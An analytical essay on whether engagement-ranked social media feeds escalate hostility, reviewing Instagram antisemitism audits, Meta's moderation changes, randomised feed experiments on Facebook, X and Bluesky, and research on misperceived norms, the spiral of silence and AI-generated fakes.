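In November 2026 the Nexus Project, which studies antisemitism, published *A Guide To Antisemitism On The New Instagram*. In the report's best-known test, researchers used a new account that followed only Instagram's official account. They searched for "synagogue" and watched a few of the suggested videos, the first of which was an AI-generated scene of Jews worshipping the Antichrist. In less than an hour, antisemitic posts filled nearly the whole feed. When the researchers reported videos, Instagram repeatedly replied that the videos did not break its rules.

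The Nexus Project used only a few accounts. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Instagram’s Algorithm Is Promoting Antisemitic Content, Report Finds*, got similar search results on a decoy account, then repeated the exercise on a new one without liking or following anything. Hateful posts appeared in that feed within 20 minutes, although Harrison Dupré had tapped on some of the antisemitic posts in the search results and browsed the accounts that shared them.

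Meta objected that a new account created to engage with such content does not represent genuine use. That is a fair criticism of any claim about what typical users see, because the recommender has almost no other activity to base its choices on. The TikTok bots in the earlier audit got feeds full of cooking videos for the same reason. But the objection doesn't explain why Instagram had so many antisemitic videos to recommend when its rules forbid claims that Jews control governments or banks.

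The tests can't show that Instagram has become worse, because nobody ran the same searches in 2024. The same is true of Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Engineered Exposure* (2026), which documented 100 inflammatory posts that Instagram recommended over four days in March. Its researchers were looking for such posts, and 100 is a small number for a platform of Instagram's size, although the posts had drawn 5.3 million likes.

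According to the Nexus report, Meta has stopped demoting posts that its systems flag as possible rule violations. In 2018, Zuckerberg proposed similar demotions for borderline posts. If the report is right, Meta has weakened both its limit on what people can post and one of the main tools for discouraging posts that come close to that limit.

User reports don't seem to be an adequate replacement. According to Jewish Insider (2026), Instagram failed to remove 93% of the extremist and hateful content that the ADL reported. The Jerusalem Post's *Antisemitic social media content often stays online despite users flagging* describes a test in which platforms removed about 19% of the antisemitic content that people flagged and 18% of what nobody flagged.

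Moderation is therefore probably the strongest day-to-day restraint on content, but a company can loosen it whenever it likes. In the earlier drift example, a ceiling restrained content only while it stayed fixed.

### People who leave

Audiences could restrain escalation by turning away. About 42% of Americans said in 2022 that they actively avoided the news, up from 38% in 2017. Nearly half of those avoiding it blamed its effect on their mood, according to Reason. Politicians can lose people's interest too. According to SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Matthew Feinberg and Jeremy Frimer found that people see incivility as morally distasteful and don't want to hear more from uncivil politicians, even ones who have caught their attention.

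Distaste doesn't always lead people to leave, though. In the conversations that Avalle and colleagues studied, fewer people took part as a thread went on, but the decline had no consistent relationship with the thread's toxicity. A survey covered by 404 Media found that users of Meta's platforms felt less safe after the 2025 change, but Meta gained users and increased its revenue in the following year.

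When people do leave, they can make the problem worse for those who stay. Suppose 100 people see an insulting post. Forty enjoy a fight, and half of them reply. The other 60 dislike insults, and a tenth of them reply, so the reply rate is 26%. If half of the people who dislike insults then quit the platform, the next such post gets 23 replies from 70 people, or 33%. Software that ranks posts by reply rate is now more likely to promote insults, although nobody's taste has changed. Blumer and Kleinberg found that the most active users on Reddit also produce the most toxic behaviour, so a platform may lose little engagement when quieter users leave.

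Losing users therefore strongly restrains a platform only if those users are valuable enough for it to notice and it works out why they left. The penny newspapers faced a simpler version of this problem, because a reader who switched to the Times was a lost sale the next morning.

### Advertisers and the law

Advertisers can act much faster than users. They helped close the News of the World within days, but that was one newspaper with a limited number of large clients. In July 2020 more than a thousand companies joined a boycott of Facebook over hate speech, yet Facebook's revenue that quarter still rose about 22% from a year earlier. Facebook had millions of small advertisers, many of whom had no equally good place to advertise.

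Even a costly advertiser boycott may not change a platform's policies. In July 2023 Elon Musk said that X's advertising revenue had fallen by about half, yet X did not return to its old moderation policies. In 2026 the ADL warned that Meta's looser rules could reduce its advertising revenue, as Fox Business' *ADL warns Meta policy shift could hurt ad revenue* reported. Meta's accounts so far show little sign of this. Advertisers probably have strong influence over a single scandalous programme or creator, but little over a dominant platform or an owner who is prepared to lose money.

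Legal limits are firm where they apply, but they cover only some kinds of provocation. Fines helped push Stern off ordinary radio, and two governments blocked Grok within weeks when people were using it to undress women in photos. But American indecency rules dealt with sex and excretion, so Limbaugh could express contempt for political opponents every day without risking a fine under them. The US constitution also protects most insulting and hateful speech, and a federal law shields platforms from most liability for what their users post. Newer laws in some countries impose wider duties on platforms.

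### A platform's long-term interest

Facebook's parent company, Meta (2023), told US senators in written answers that pushing people toward increasingly extreme content was against its financial and reputational interests. It said that keeping someone online for a few extra minutes would be "self-defeating" if the bad experience made that person less likely to come back.

A more provocative feed can reduce the total time users spend on a platform, even if it raises daily use. Suppose the average user spends 30 minutes a day on the platform and has a 5% chance of quitting each year, which means an average stay of 20 years. A more provocative feed raises daily use by 10%, to 33 minutes. If it also raises the chance of quitting to 6%, the average stay falls to less than 17 years, and the platform loses more time than it gains. The gain and loss are equal when the chance of quitting is 5.5%,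 so a company that plans for the long term should worry about even a small increase in departures.

The risk of losing users limits provocative content only if such content makes people quit and companies look for that effect. The evidence that it makes people quit is thin. A two-week test would easily detect three extra minutes of use a day, but an extra half a percentage point of users leaving each year would be much harder to detect. Some people who hate the feed may also stay because their friends are there.

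Meta offered its 2018 ranking change as proof that it puts long-term value first. The change cut the time people spent on Facebook by 50 million hours a day, and the company lost billions of dollars in market value. This is evidence that Facebook will sometimes give up engagement. But according to European political parties, the same change rewarded attacks on opponents. A feed can become more hostile even as people spend less time on it, so the fall in time spent doesn't show that Facebook held back provocative content.

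One senator asked Meta whether it measured if angry content drew more engagement, and what it had found. Meta answered that its systems were not designed to reward provocative content, and listed some controls users could change. It gave no results, although Zuckerberg's 2018 note had drawn on the company's own research into engagement with borderline posts.

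## What experiments show about effects on political attitudes

Meta ran experiments with academics during the 2020 US election. According to Tech Policy Press' *We know a little about Meta's break glass measures*, the company has cited the results as proof that its platforms influence politics less than many people assume.

Experiments matter here because people who already dislike the other party may seek out hostile posts. Assigning feeds at random removes that problem.

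Experiments have produced quite different results depending on which feeds the researchers compare. Some experiments take the ranked feed away from people who are used to it. Others give it to people who had avoided it, or keep it but move one kind of post up or down.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on consenting Facebook and Instagram users that ran from late September to late December 2020. A random group got a chronological feed, while the others kept the ranked one. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil content on Facebook. The chronological feed had no significant effect on affective polarisation, issue polarisation or political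 knowledge.

Of two companion experiments on Facebook, one removed reshared posts from people's feeds and the other showed people less content from sources that shared their politics. Neither changed political attitudes, according to *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, a Niskanen Center interview with Andy Guess.

"No significant change" can mean that an effect is tiny or that an experiment was too small to detect it. According to the economist Tom Cunningham on the blog tecunningham (2023), all three experiments estimated effects on affective polarisation of less than 0.03 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about ±0.03. Over forty years, affective polarisation in the United States rose by about 1.1 standard deviations, or 25 points on a 100-point scale. On that scale, 0.03 standard deviations is roughly 0.7 points, slightly more than the average annual rise.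 The experiments are therefore good evidence against a large, quick effect on individual users, but they could have missed a smaller effect that would matter if it built up over a decade.

A chronological feed also changes several things at once. Seeing fewer insults might make people feel warmer toward the other party, while seeing more politics and more dubious news might make them feel colder. If so, the two effects could cancel out, and the experiment would detect neither.

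### The emergency measures

During the study, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud around the election. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that these changes altered the ranked feed that Guess and colleagues were using for comparison, and that Guess and colleagues had not reported this in their paper.

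Guess and colleagues found that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the ranked feed than of the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues found in a separate set of Facebook data that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election, probably because of the emergency changes.

For every 100 untrustworthy posts in the chronological feed, a ranked feed of the same length contained about 59. If Meta's emergency changes had cut that number by 24%, it would have been about 78 without them, and the ranked feed would have had 22% fewer untrustworthy posts than the chronological feed rather than 41% fewer. This estimate is rough because the two studies defined "untrustworthy" differently and their periods only partly overlap. A surge of false election claims could also have hidden some of the effect of Meta's changes, in which case the difference between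 the feeds would be even smaller without them.

Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. That is a fair answer to the general objection, but readers could not have learned from it that the ranking had changed partway through the experiment.

The criticism weakens the finding about untrustworthy content more than the one about attitudes. Cunningham notes that participants answered the attitude questions after about six weeks on average, close to election day. The drop that Bagchi and colleagues measured began on 3 November, so a typical participant had seen most of the content before the drop began. But Meta has not published the timing of most of the 63 changes, and Cunningham adds that Facebook had already sharply reduced partisan content before the experiments. The ranked feed in the study may therefore have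 been unusually mild throughout.

Researchers can avoid this problem by building the ranking themselves. Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment on Bluesky, which lets outsiders write their own feeds. The researchers randomly gave 2,000 American users one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. After the election, people with the engagement-based feed saw 57.3% more political posts than people with the chronological one, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling*. The researchers would know if anyone altered these feeds, but an imitation of a commercial feed may leave out something important about the original.

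### Switching the ranking on

The Facebook and Instagram experiment took the ranking away from people who had probably used it for years. Gauthier and colleagues tested both removing the ranking and introducing it on X, where users could choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the ranked feed. In summer 2023 the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Some people therefore had to switch the ranking on, others had to switch it off, and the rest kept the feed they already had.

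The table compares people who switched feeds with those who started on the same feed and kept it. Differences are in standard deviations. For opinions, positive numbers mean a more conservative position or, on Ukraine, a more pro-Kremlin one.

| Outcome | Switched ranking on | Switched ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Investigations of Trump are unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
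| War in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| All policy and news opinions combined | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All the effects of switching the ranking on were statistically significant except the last, and none of the effects of switching it off were. About 25% of the people who switched to the ranked feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

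The estimated effect of switching on the ranked feed is based on the 1,206 participants who began with the chronological feed, so it is less precise than an estimate from the full sample of 4,965 would be. The 95% confidence interval for the combined opinions runs from 0.04 to 0.21. About three times as many people began with the ranked feed, so if switching it off had moved opinions back by 0.12, the experiment should have detected that easily.

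The researchers attribute the effect to people changing which accounts they follow. X's ranked feed contained 58% fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological feed and 27% more from political activists. It also contained about 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal ones. People who switched the ranking on started following more conservative activists. At the end of the experiment, posts from conservative accounts were 60% more common in their chronological feeds than in those of people who had never switched.

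The ranking had changed what these people would see without it. If it had done the same years earlier for the people who started with the ranked feed, they would still follow the accounts it had led them to after it was switched off, so their opinions would be unlikely to change much. This would help explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect in 2020. It also means that a chronological feed may not show what people would see if ranking had never existed.

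The explanation is plausible but not fully tested. The researchers combined results from two groups rather than following the same people as the ranking was switched on and later off. One group had deliberately avoided X's default feed, and its members were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for these differences did not change the result, but people who seek out a chronological feed may also react differently when they lose it.

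Gauthier and colleagues also argue that their explanation fits experiments in which people leave a platform, because leaving also removes the accounts they follow. They cite a 2018 study in which a month away from Facebook reduced political polarisation. But Cunningham found that much of that reduction came from a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. Without that question, the effect halves and is no longer significant. The study also found no significant effect on affective polarisation.

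The shift on X was toward conservative positions, which are not necessarily more extreme. It seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to be sure. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks the ranking promoted whatever was most engaging, and that this happened to be conservative. The same kind of ranking might push people to the left on another platform or in another country.

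### Moving hostile posts up or down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in *Science* in November 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed the position of one kind of post rather than replacing the whole feed. They recruited American X users in summer 2024 and had them install a browser extension that reordered their ranked feeds as they loaded, which didn't require X's cooperation.

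A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices, support for political violence and opposition to working across party lines. The extension treated a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. By this measure, hostile posts made up about a third of the political posts participants saw and roughly a tenth of everything in their feeds.

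The study consisted of two experiments, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted extra hostile posts that agreed with the reader's own politics. Both lasted ten days, but the extension left the feeds alone for the first three. The day after the experiment ended, participants rated how warmly they felt toward supporters of the other party, from 0 to 100:

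| Experiment | Change in hostile posts seen | Change in warmth toward the other party | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | −91% | +2.11 points | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| More hostile posts | +23% | −2.48 points | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Both intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be very small. But the effects point in opposite directions, as expected if hostile posts make people dislike the other party, and chance alone is unlikely to produce both. About three quarters of participants said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience on X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

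Surprisingly, adding 23% more hostile posts had about as large an effect as removing 91% of them. The added posts all took the reader's side, while the removed posts came from both sides, and attacks on the other party may increase dislike of it more when they come from the reader's own side. The estimates are also so imprecise that one effect could be several times the size of the other.

Piccardi and colleagues also asked people about their emotions while they scrolled. Those who saw fewer hostile posts were about 5 points less angry on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more were about 5 points angrier. By the final survey, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in emotions, but the difference in feelings toward the other party remained.

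Answers to a broad survey question about the other party shifted when Piccardi and colleagues changed the relevant posts. This counts against the explanation that earlier studies found no effect because broad questions are too blunt to detect one. *What can we learn from the first studies of Facebook's and Instagram's roles in the US 2020 election?*, published by Tech Policy Press, describes an internal Facebook study that tested large ranking changes on an even bigger sample and found no effect on people's general well-being. Facebook's researchers concluded that they should ask about specific experiences instead. That may be good advice, but the earlier null results may have occurred because a chronological feed is a poor way of removing the posts that matter.

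Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than milder ones. Moving the hostile posts also had no significant effect on how long people spent on X or how often they liked and shared posts. Hostility therefore seems to have added no engagement in this sample, which is some evidence against the escalation claim.

### Two points and three years

Stanford University (2025) told the public that the two-point improvement was equal to the change in American attitudes over about three years. The arithmetic is roughly right, since Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* that affective polarisation has risen by about 0.6 points a year over the long run, which makes 2.1 points equal to about three and a half years of change. But readers could wrongly conclude from the comparison that a week of better ranking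 reversed three years of rising polarisation.

Piccardi and colleagues measured feelings one day after the experiment, whereas the national trend is a lasting change. The two-point effect is therefore not equivalent to a two-point change in the trend. The experiment doesn't show whether the effect would fade within days or would last and grow if the change to the feed were permanent.

If one week without hostile posts improves feelings by two points, ten weeks will not necessarily improve them by twenty, because most of the benefit may come as soon as the posts disappear.

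The two figures also come from different populations. The national trend covers all Americans, while the experiment covered Democrats and Republicans who used X in a desktop browser and had at least some politics in their feeds. Science Media Centre Spain quotes a survey estimate that 21% of American adults use X. If the change improved each of those users' feelings by 2.1 points and affected nobody else, the national average would improve by about 0.44 points, equal in size to roughly nine months of the trend.

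The figure of 0.6 points describes the gap between people's feelings toward the two parties, but Piccardi and colleagues measured only feelings toward the other party. This smaller mismatch probably matters little, because nearly all of the American trend comes from growing dislike of the other party.

Even a perfect match would not show that feeds caused the trend. Just as aspirin can cure a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of aspirin, changing feeds could reverse a trend that something else caused.

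### From individuals to a whole society

All of these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people, or at most a small fraction of a platform's users, while everyone else's feeds stayed the same. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) argues that such experiments can miss effects on society as a whole, and uses a power grid as an analogy. Suppose engineers test whether surges in demand cause blackouts by creating surges at a few randomly chosen substations. The rest of the grid compensates, and there is no blackout. If they create surges at many substations, the whole grid goes down, including the substations they left alone. In both cases, the substations with surges end up in the same state as those without, so the engineers could wrongly conclude that surges do not cause blackouts.

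On social media, someone with a chronological feed still sees posts that friends found through the ranked feed and shared. They also talk to people whose opinions the ranking may have influenced. A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that reordering one person's feed directly reduces their hostility by 0.5 points, and that people also pick up 80% of any change in their friends' average hostility. An experiment on isolated individuals will find an effect of 0.5. But if the platform reorders everybody's feed, the friends' improvement adds another 0.4 points, the response to that adds 0.32, and so on:

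society-wide effect = individual effect / (1 − share picked up from friends) = 0.5 / (1 − 0.8) = 2.5

In this invented example, the effect on society is five times what the experiment found. If people picked up only 10% of their friends' hostility, the society-wide effect would be barely larger than the individual one.

Ranking may also affect attitudes by changing what creators post. Like the audits of feeds, an experiment that compares ranked and chronological feeds misses any shift by politicians towards more hardline posts, because the shift reaches both groups. A few thousand people with reordered feeds are also far too few to give politicians a reason to change what they post.

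Short experiments can also miss effects that build up over time. Bak-Coleman and colleagues imagine asking long-time users of the language app Duolingo to stop for a week. They would still speak the language, but that wouldn't mean the app had taught them nothing. Short experiments can even show the opposite of the long-term effect. Smokers who quit for two weeks become irritable and gain weight, so a two-week trial would make smoking look beneficial.

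These points make it reasonable to doubt that the null results settle the matter, but they are not evidence that society-wide effects exist. Cunningham guesses that social media's total effect on polarisation could be 10 or 20 times what the 2020 experiments would measure. If the individual effect is zero, give or take 0.03 standard deviations, then multiplying by 20 gives zero, give or take 0.6. That range includes an increase equal to more than half of the rise in American polarisation over forty years, and an equally large decrease, with Facebook's ranking making the country much less polarised than it would otherwise have been. Anyone who uses the multiplier to argue that the increase is possible has to accept that the decrease is possible too.

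Choosing between them takes other evidence, and Cunningham thinks it mostly suggests that social media is not the main cause of American polarisation. Polarisation had been rising in the US for about twenty years before social media existed. Between 1996 and 2012 it rose fastest in the groups least likely to be online. It has not risen consistently across other countries that adopted the same platforms. Americans also get a lot of partisan news from cable television and talk radio. This evidence doesn't rule out a smaller contribution from social media, or a larger one since 2012.

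Studies of whole regions give more worrying results. Some compare places that got internet access earlier with places that got it later, where the timing depended partly on chance. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that these studies fairly consistently link social media or internet access to more hate crime, lower trust and more support for populists. Because everyone in a region gets access at about the same time, these comparisons can detect effects that spread between friends. But they measure the effect of the internet or a platform as a whole, so they can't separate the effect of ranking from that of everything else that came with it. Facebook changed its ranking for all users at once in 2018, which left no randomly chosen group on the old ranking for comparison.

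A platform could get closer to an answer by randomising whole groups of friends instead of individuals, which is one of the approaches Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend. If hostility spreads between friends, treating an entire group should affect each member more than treating that person alone. The experiment would still miss most of the effect on creators, because a politician with a national audience would keep writing for the feed that most people have.

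## What escalation would do to public culture

In 1968 most white Americans greatly overestimated how many white Americans supported racial segregation. *From Extreme to Mainstream* (Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin, 2020) gives this as an example of pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately reject a view, wrongly believe that most others accept it, and act accordingly. Public culture includes what people believe about one another, so it can deteriorate even while private opinions stay the same. The experiments on feeds mostly asked people about their own attitudes, which would not reveal mistaken beliefs about other people's attitudes.

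The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas wrote the best-known account of what public debate needs. *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere* (1962) describes how people in eighteenth-century coffee houses and salons met to discuss the news and criticise their governments. In Habermas's ideal, anyone can join the discussion, it concerns matters that affect everybody, and the better argument wins, whoever makes it, without control by the state or commercial interests. Habermas thought that by the mid-twentieth century, advertising and commercial mass media had seriously damaged public debate, because they turned a public that debated culture into one that consumed it. A 2022 book by Habermas extends the argument to online platforms, where people can publish without an editor and the public may break up into groups that talk only among themselves.

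The ideal of the coffee-house public is still useful for working out what escalation could damage, although the philosopher Nancy Fraser objected in 1990 that the real coffee-house public had largely excluded women and the poor. Public debate needs people who know roughly what others think and are willing to speak, as well as some facts that nearly everyone accepts.

### A false picture of other people

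The University of Bath's *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory* (2026) reports that 10% of social media users produce over 90% of political content. beSpacific's *Small fraction of hyperactive social media users* reprints the abstract of a 2024 review by Claire Robertson, Kareena del Rosario and Jay Van Bavel, who argue that norms on social media tend to be more extreme than norms offline, and that people mistake these distorted norms for the real ones.

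Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *social media makes you weird* (2024) quotes the review's figure that 3% of active accounts are toxic and produce 33% of all content. The figure comes from a study of Reddit that counted an account as toxic if it had posted even one severely toxic comment in 18 months, and the 33% includes everything those accounts posted, not only their toxic comments. It partly reflects how much some people post, because people who comment more have more chances to be counted as toxic. If every comment had a one in 1,000 chance of being severely toxic, whoever wrote it, a person with 10 comments would have a 1% chance of being counted as toxic, and a person with 2,000 comments would have an 86% chance.

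Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, explained the Reddit study's method to Americans and asked them to guess the result. On average, participants thought 43% of accounts had posted something severely toxic. They also guessed that 47% of Facebook users had shared false news, when the real figure was 8.5%. But their guess for how much of Reddit's content the toxic accounts produced was close, at 38% compared with the actual 33%. They seem to have had a fair idea of how much content these accounts produced, but greatly overestimated how many accounts there were.

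The size of the error depends on how "severely toxic" is defined. The 3% figure includes only accounts that posted comments nine out of ten people would find severely toxic. If the threshold is five out of ten, 33% of accounts qualify, and the average guess is only about 8 points too high.

It is also unclear whether feeds cause the error. People generally tend to overestimate the size of small groups, and participants who spent more time on social media did not guess significantly worse. Lee and colleagues suggest that news coverage may contribute. *The representation of adolescent social media use*, a review of British newspapers, found that 109 of 302 articles about teenagers and social media highlighted the risk of harmful content.

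People who learned the true figures from Lee and colleagues felt better and saw less moral decline in the country than a comparison group did, but they were no less cynical and no more trusting of people in general.

Readers also tend to overestimate the outrage behind individual posts. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2023) used software to find tweets about American politics and messaged the people who posted them within 15 minutes, asking how outraged they had felt on a scale from 1 to 7. Other people who read the tweets overestimated this outrage by about 0.6 points, but they did not overestimate happiness. People who relied more on social media for political news tended to overestimate outrage more, with a correlation of about 0.2.

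The error may have come from the people who wrote the posts rather than from the readers. Some may write more angrily than they feel, which would fit the earlier evidence that people learn to post outrage because it earns likes. Others may have played down their anger when university researchers asked about it. Brady and colleagues could not fully separate the writers' part in the error from the readers'.

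They also built two mock feeds from these tweets. The tweets' writers had reported the same outrage in both, but one feed used tweets whose outrage readers had greatly overestimated. People who saw that feed rated its members' outrage at 5.8 out of 7, compared with 3.5 for the other feed. They thought outraged posts were more acceptable there, and they guessed that its members would rate their political opponents at 16 out of 100 for warmth, compared with 48. Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, reproduced the results after correcting an error that had duplicated some data in the first three of the original paper's five studies.

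The gap between the feeds is unsurprising, because the researchers selected one feed's tweets for sounding angrier than their writers felt. The more informative result is that people rated this feed as a whole at 5.8 for anger, while its tweets averaged 5.3 when other people read them one at a time. The angriest tweets probably influenced the rating of the whole feed more than the rest did.

A constant error of 0.6 points leads to escalation only if people act on it, for example by posting more angrily to fit in, so that the next reader sees an angrier feed and overestimates again.

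### Learning that a view is popular

Bursztyn and colleagues tested whether people act on what they think others believe. In 2018 they recruited 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh area, where Hillary Clinton had won the county in the 2016 presidential election but Donald Trump had won the wider metropolitan area. The researchers could therefore truthfully tell half the participants that Clinton had won and the other half that Trump had. They then offered everybody an extra dollar to authorise a donation to a group that wants to reduce immigration, and quoted its founder's view that European-American culture needs "a European-American majority, and a clear one at that".

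Half of the participants were sure of anonymity. The rest had reason to think that other local participants might see their names next to their decisions. The table shows how many authorised the donation:

| What participants learned | Anonymous | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton won | 30% | 20% |
| Trump won | 31% | 33% |

The news that Trump had won removed the stigma of showing hostility to immigrants in public. It probably didn't make people more hostile, because it made almost no difference to what they did anonymously. People who heard that Trump had won estimated that 50% of local voters agreed with the founder's statement, while those who heard that Clinton had won estimated 43%.

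In a second experiment, 1,830 Democrats divided $2 between themselves and someone who had authorised the donation. They gave 78 to 81 cents on average if the donor had acted anonymously or came from an area where Clinton had won. If the donor had acted publicly in an area where Trump had won, they gave 88 cents, and the share who gave nothing fell from about 20% to 8%. The participants may have thought the donor was going along with the neighbours. So when a view looks popular, even people who dislike it may punish its supporters less.

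This is good evidence that perceived norms can change quickly and affect what people do. It also suggests that such a change can stall. Public donations rose until they roughly matched anonymous ones, and by then few people were still hiding their views. For the change to go further, people who disagree would have to start pretending to agree, or hearing the view more often would have to persuade them. Bursztyn and colleagues think persuasion is possible over time, but saw no change in private views in their experiment.

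This is hard to apply to feeds, mainly because an election result is strong evidence of what the neighbours think, while a feed is weak evidence, and many users know that. Brady's mock feeds changed what people considered acceptable, but only on an invented network of strangers. No participant in either study saw an angry feed and then had to decide what to say in front of people they knew.

Perceived norms can also become stricter. In *Pluralistic ignorance of meta-norms*, Iwata and Shimizu (2025) found that Japanese users overestimated how harshly others thought people should be punished for controversial posts. A crowd could therefore punish someone more harshly than most of its members would like.

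### Who stops talking

If moderate people think everybody else is furious, they may keep quiet, which makes the furious look even more numerous. The political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann called this process the spiral of silence in the 1970s.

*Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2026) compared two large national surveys and found that political posting had fallen by nearly half on both Facebook and X. People with the strongest feelings for one party and against the other posted most in both years, and the link between partisan feeling and posting grew stronger, especially on X. The share of Americans using no social media rose by about 12 percentage points among people aged 65 and over and about 7 points among those under 30.

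Suppose 90 moderates each write one political post a week and 10 strong partisans each write nine. The partisans write half of the 180 posts. If the moderates cut back by two thirds and the partisans by one third, the weekly total falls to 90, and the partisans write two thirds of the posts. The partisans are posting less than before, but a reader who sees only the posts would think the public had become more partisan.

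These surveys don't show that hostility drove anybody away. Posting on X fell mainly among Democrats and non-voters, after Elon Musk bought the company, while Republicans posted about as much as before. A Democratic lead of 56 percentage points among posts on X became a modest Republican lead. That looks more like one political side losing interest in the platform than moderates fleeing extremists. A researcher quoted in Baltimore Fishbowl's *Some social media platforms become more polarized reflecting a hyper partisan America* thinks such sorting is "more the consequence of polarization than the cause". Törnberg also found that posting had become slightly more evenly spread among users, which doesn't fit well with the idea that only the most vocal users remain.

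Some people who stop posting may have moved their conversations to group chats, which could be more thoughtful than anything on X. But because strangers can't read them, these chats do little to correct a false picture of the public. In *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media*, a summary of research on the gap between those who post and those who only read, Iyer (2025) notes that legislators may be misled too.

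### When any video might be fake

AI fakes can damage trust even among people they never fool. Suppose 100 genuine videos of politicians taking bribes appear in a year, along with one fake. A viewer who can't tell them apart should be 99% confident that any one of them is real. If there are 100 fakes, that confidence should fall to 50%, even for the genuine videos.

*A Multidimensional Approach for Evaluating Reality in Social Media* describes focus groups from 2024 in which many participants already assumed that most or all of what they saw was not real, or at least not the whole picture. Some judged a post partly by its metrics, such as likes, which is unreliable if software can make the post and automated accounts can like it.

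Politicians can exploit such doubts by dismissing genuine evidence as fake, a benefit that researchers call the liar's dividend. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) tested this with more than 15,000 American adults, using real scandals and invented responses attributed to the politicians involved. Falsely calling a story misinformation won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but was largely ineffective when they had seen video of it. It did not affect general trust in the media. The surveys predate cheap and convincing AI video, so video may now offer less protection against such lies.

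Lower trust could also help reliable publishers. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. Randomly chosen readers saw how hard it is to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. They trusted news less afterwards, including news from the *Süddeutsche*, but visited its site 2.5% more often in the following days. Five months later, they were about a third less likely to have cancelled their subscriptions.

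The best reason to doubt that AI will destroy trust altogether is probably that if anybody can fake a photograph, a newspaper that sends its own photographer has something valuable to sell. But the people who would buy it already read a serious newspaper. Somebody who gets news only from a feed might conclude that nothing is worth believing, or believe whatever suits their side. People could then know a great deal but share few accepted facts.

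Distrust might weaken escalation a little. The AI videos about food aid made people angry by showing them a woman behaving outrageously. Viewers who assume that every such stranger is computer-generated have less reason to be angry, although some people will share the videos anyway because they think the videos illustrate a larger truth.

### Amusement instead of anger

The media critic Neil Postman argued in *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985) that Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, in which pleasure keeps people docile, was a better guide to the future than George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. He saw the danger in television presenting news, politics and religion as entertainment, not in silly programmes. A report of a massacre would lead straight into a commercial, and viewers would take neither seriously.

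A feed places unrelated items side by side more efficiently than television did. On this view, optimising media for attention produces distracted people who each watch something different and forget about their opponents more than they hate them.

Both forecasts are compatible with people spending hours a day on their phones, but they predict different trends:

| Measure | If feeds inflame | If feeds pacify |
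|---|---|---|
| Politics as a share of viewing time | Steady or rising | Falling |
| Voting and protest among heavy users | Rising | Falling |
| Feelings about the other party among heavy users | Colder | Indifferent |

Researchers could test for fragmentation by asking pairs of strangers every year to name the week's most important event. If fewer pairs agreed each year, people would be losing their shared references, whether or not they were getting angrier.

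The evidence is mixed. TikTok filled most of the test accounts in the recent audit with cooking videos, and the fall in political posting that Törnberg reported fits Postman's forecast better than Tufekci's. But turnout in the 2020 US presidential election was the highest in more than a century, and the test accounts that showed an interest in American politics kept getting plenty of political content.

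Both forecasts could be right about different people. Markus Prior's *Post-Broadcast Democracy* (2007) argues that when cable television gave Americans more choice, those who preferred entertainment stopped watching the news and became less likely to vote. The people who remained engaged were more interested in politics and more partisan, so elections became more polarised although few individuals had changed their minds. If feeds have the same effect, the average user could become calmer while politics became angrier, and a study that measured only the average user would not detect the change in politics.

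Light entertainment can also make people more receptive to divisive politics. In *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2019) compared Italian towns that received Silvio Berlusconi's light-entertainment channels early in the 1980s with towns that received them later. People with early access were more likely to vote for Berlusconi's party in 1994. Those who had watched as children were also less civic-minded as adults, and the researchers think this made them more susceptible to populist rhetoric.

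### Whether feeds make people hostile

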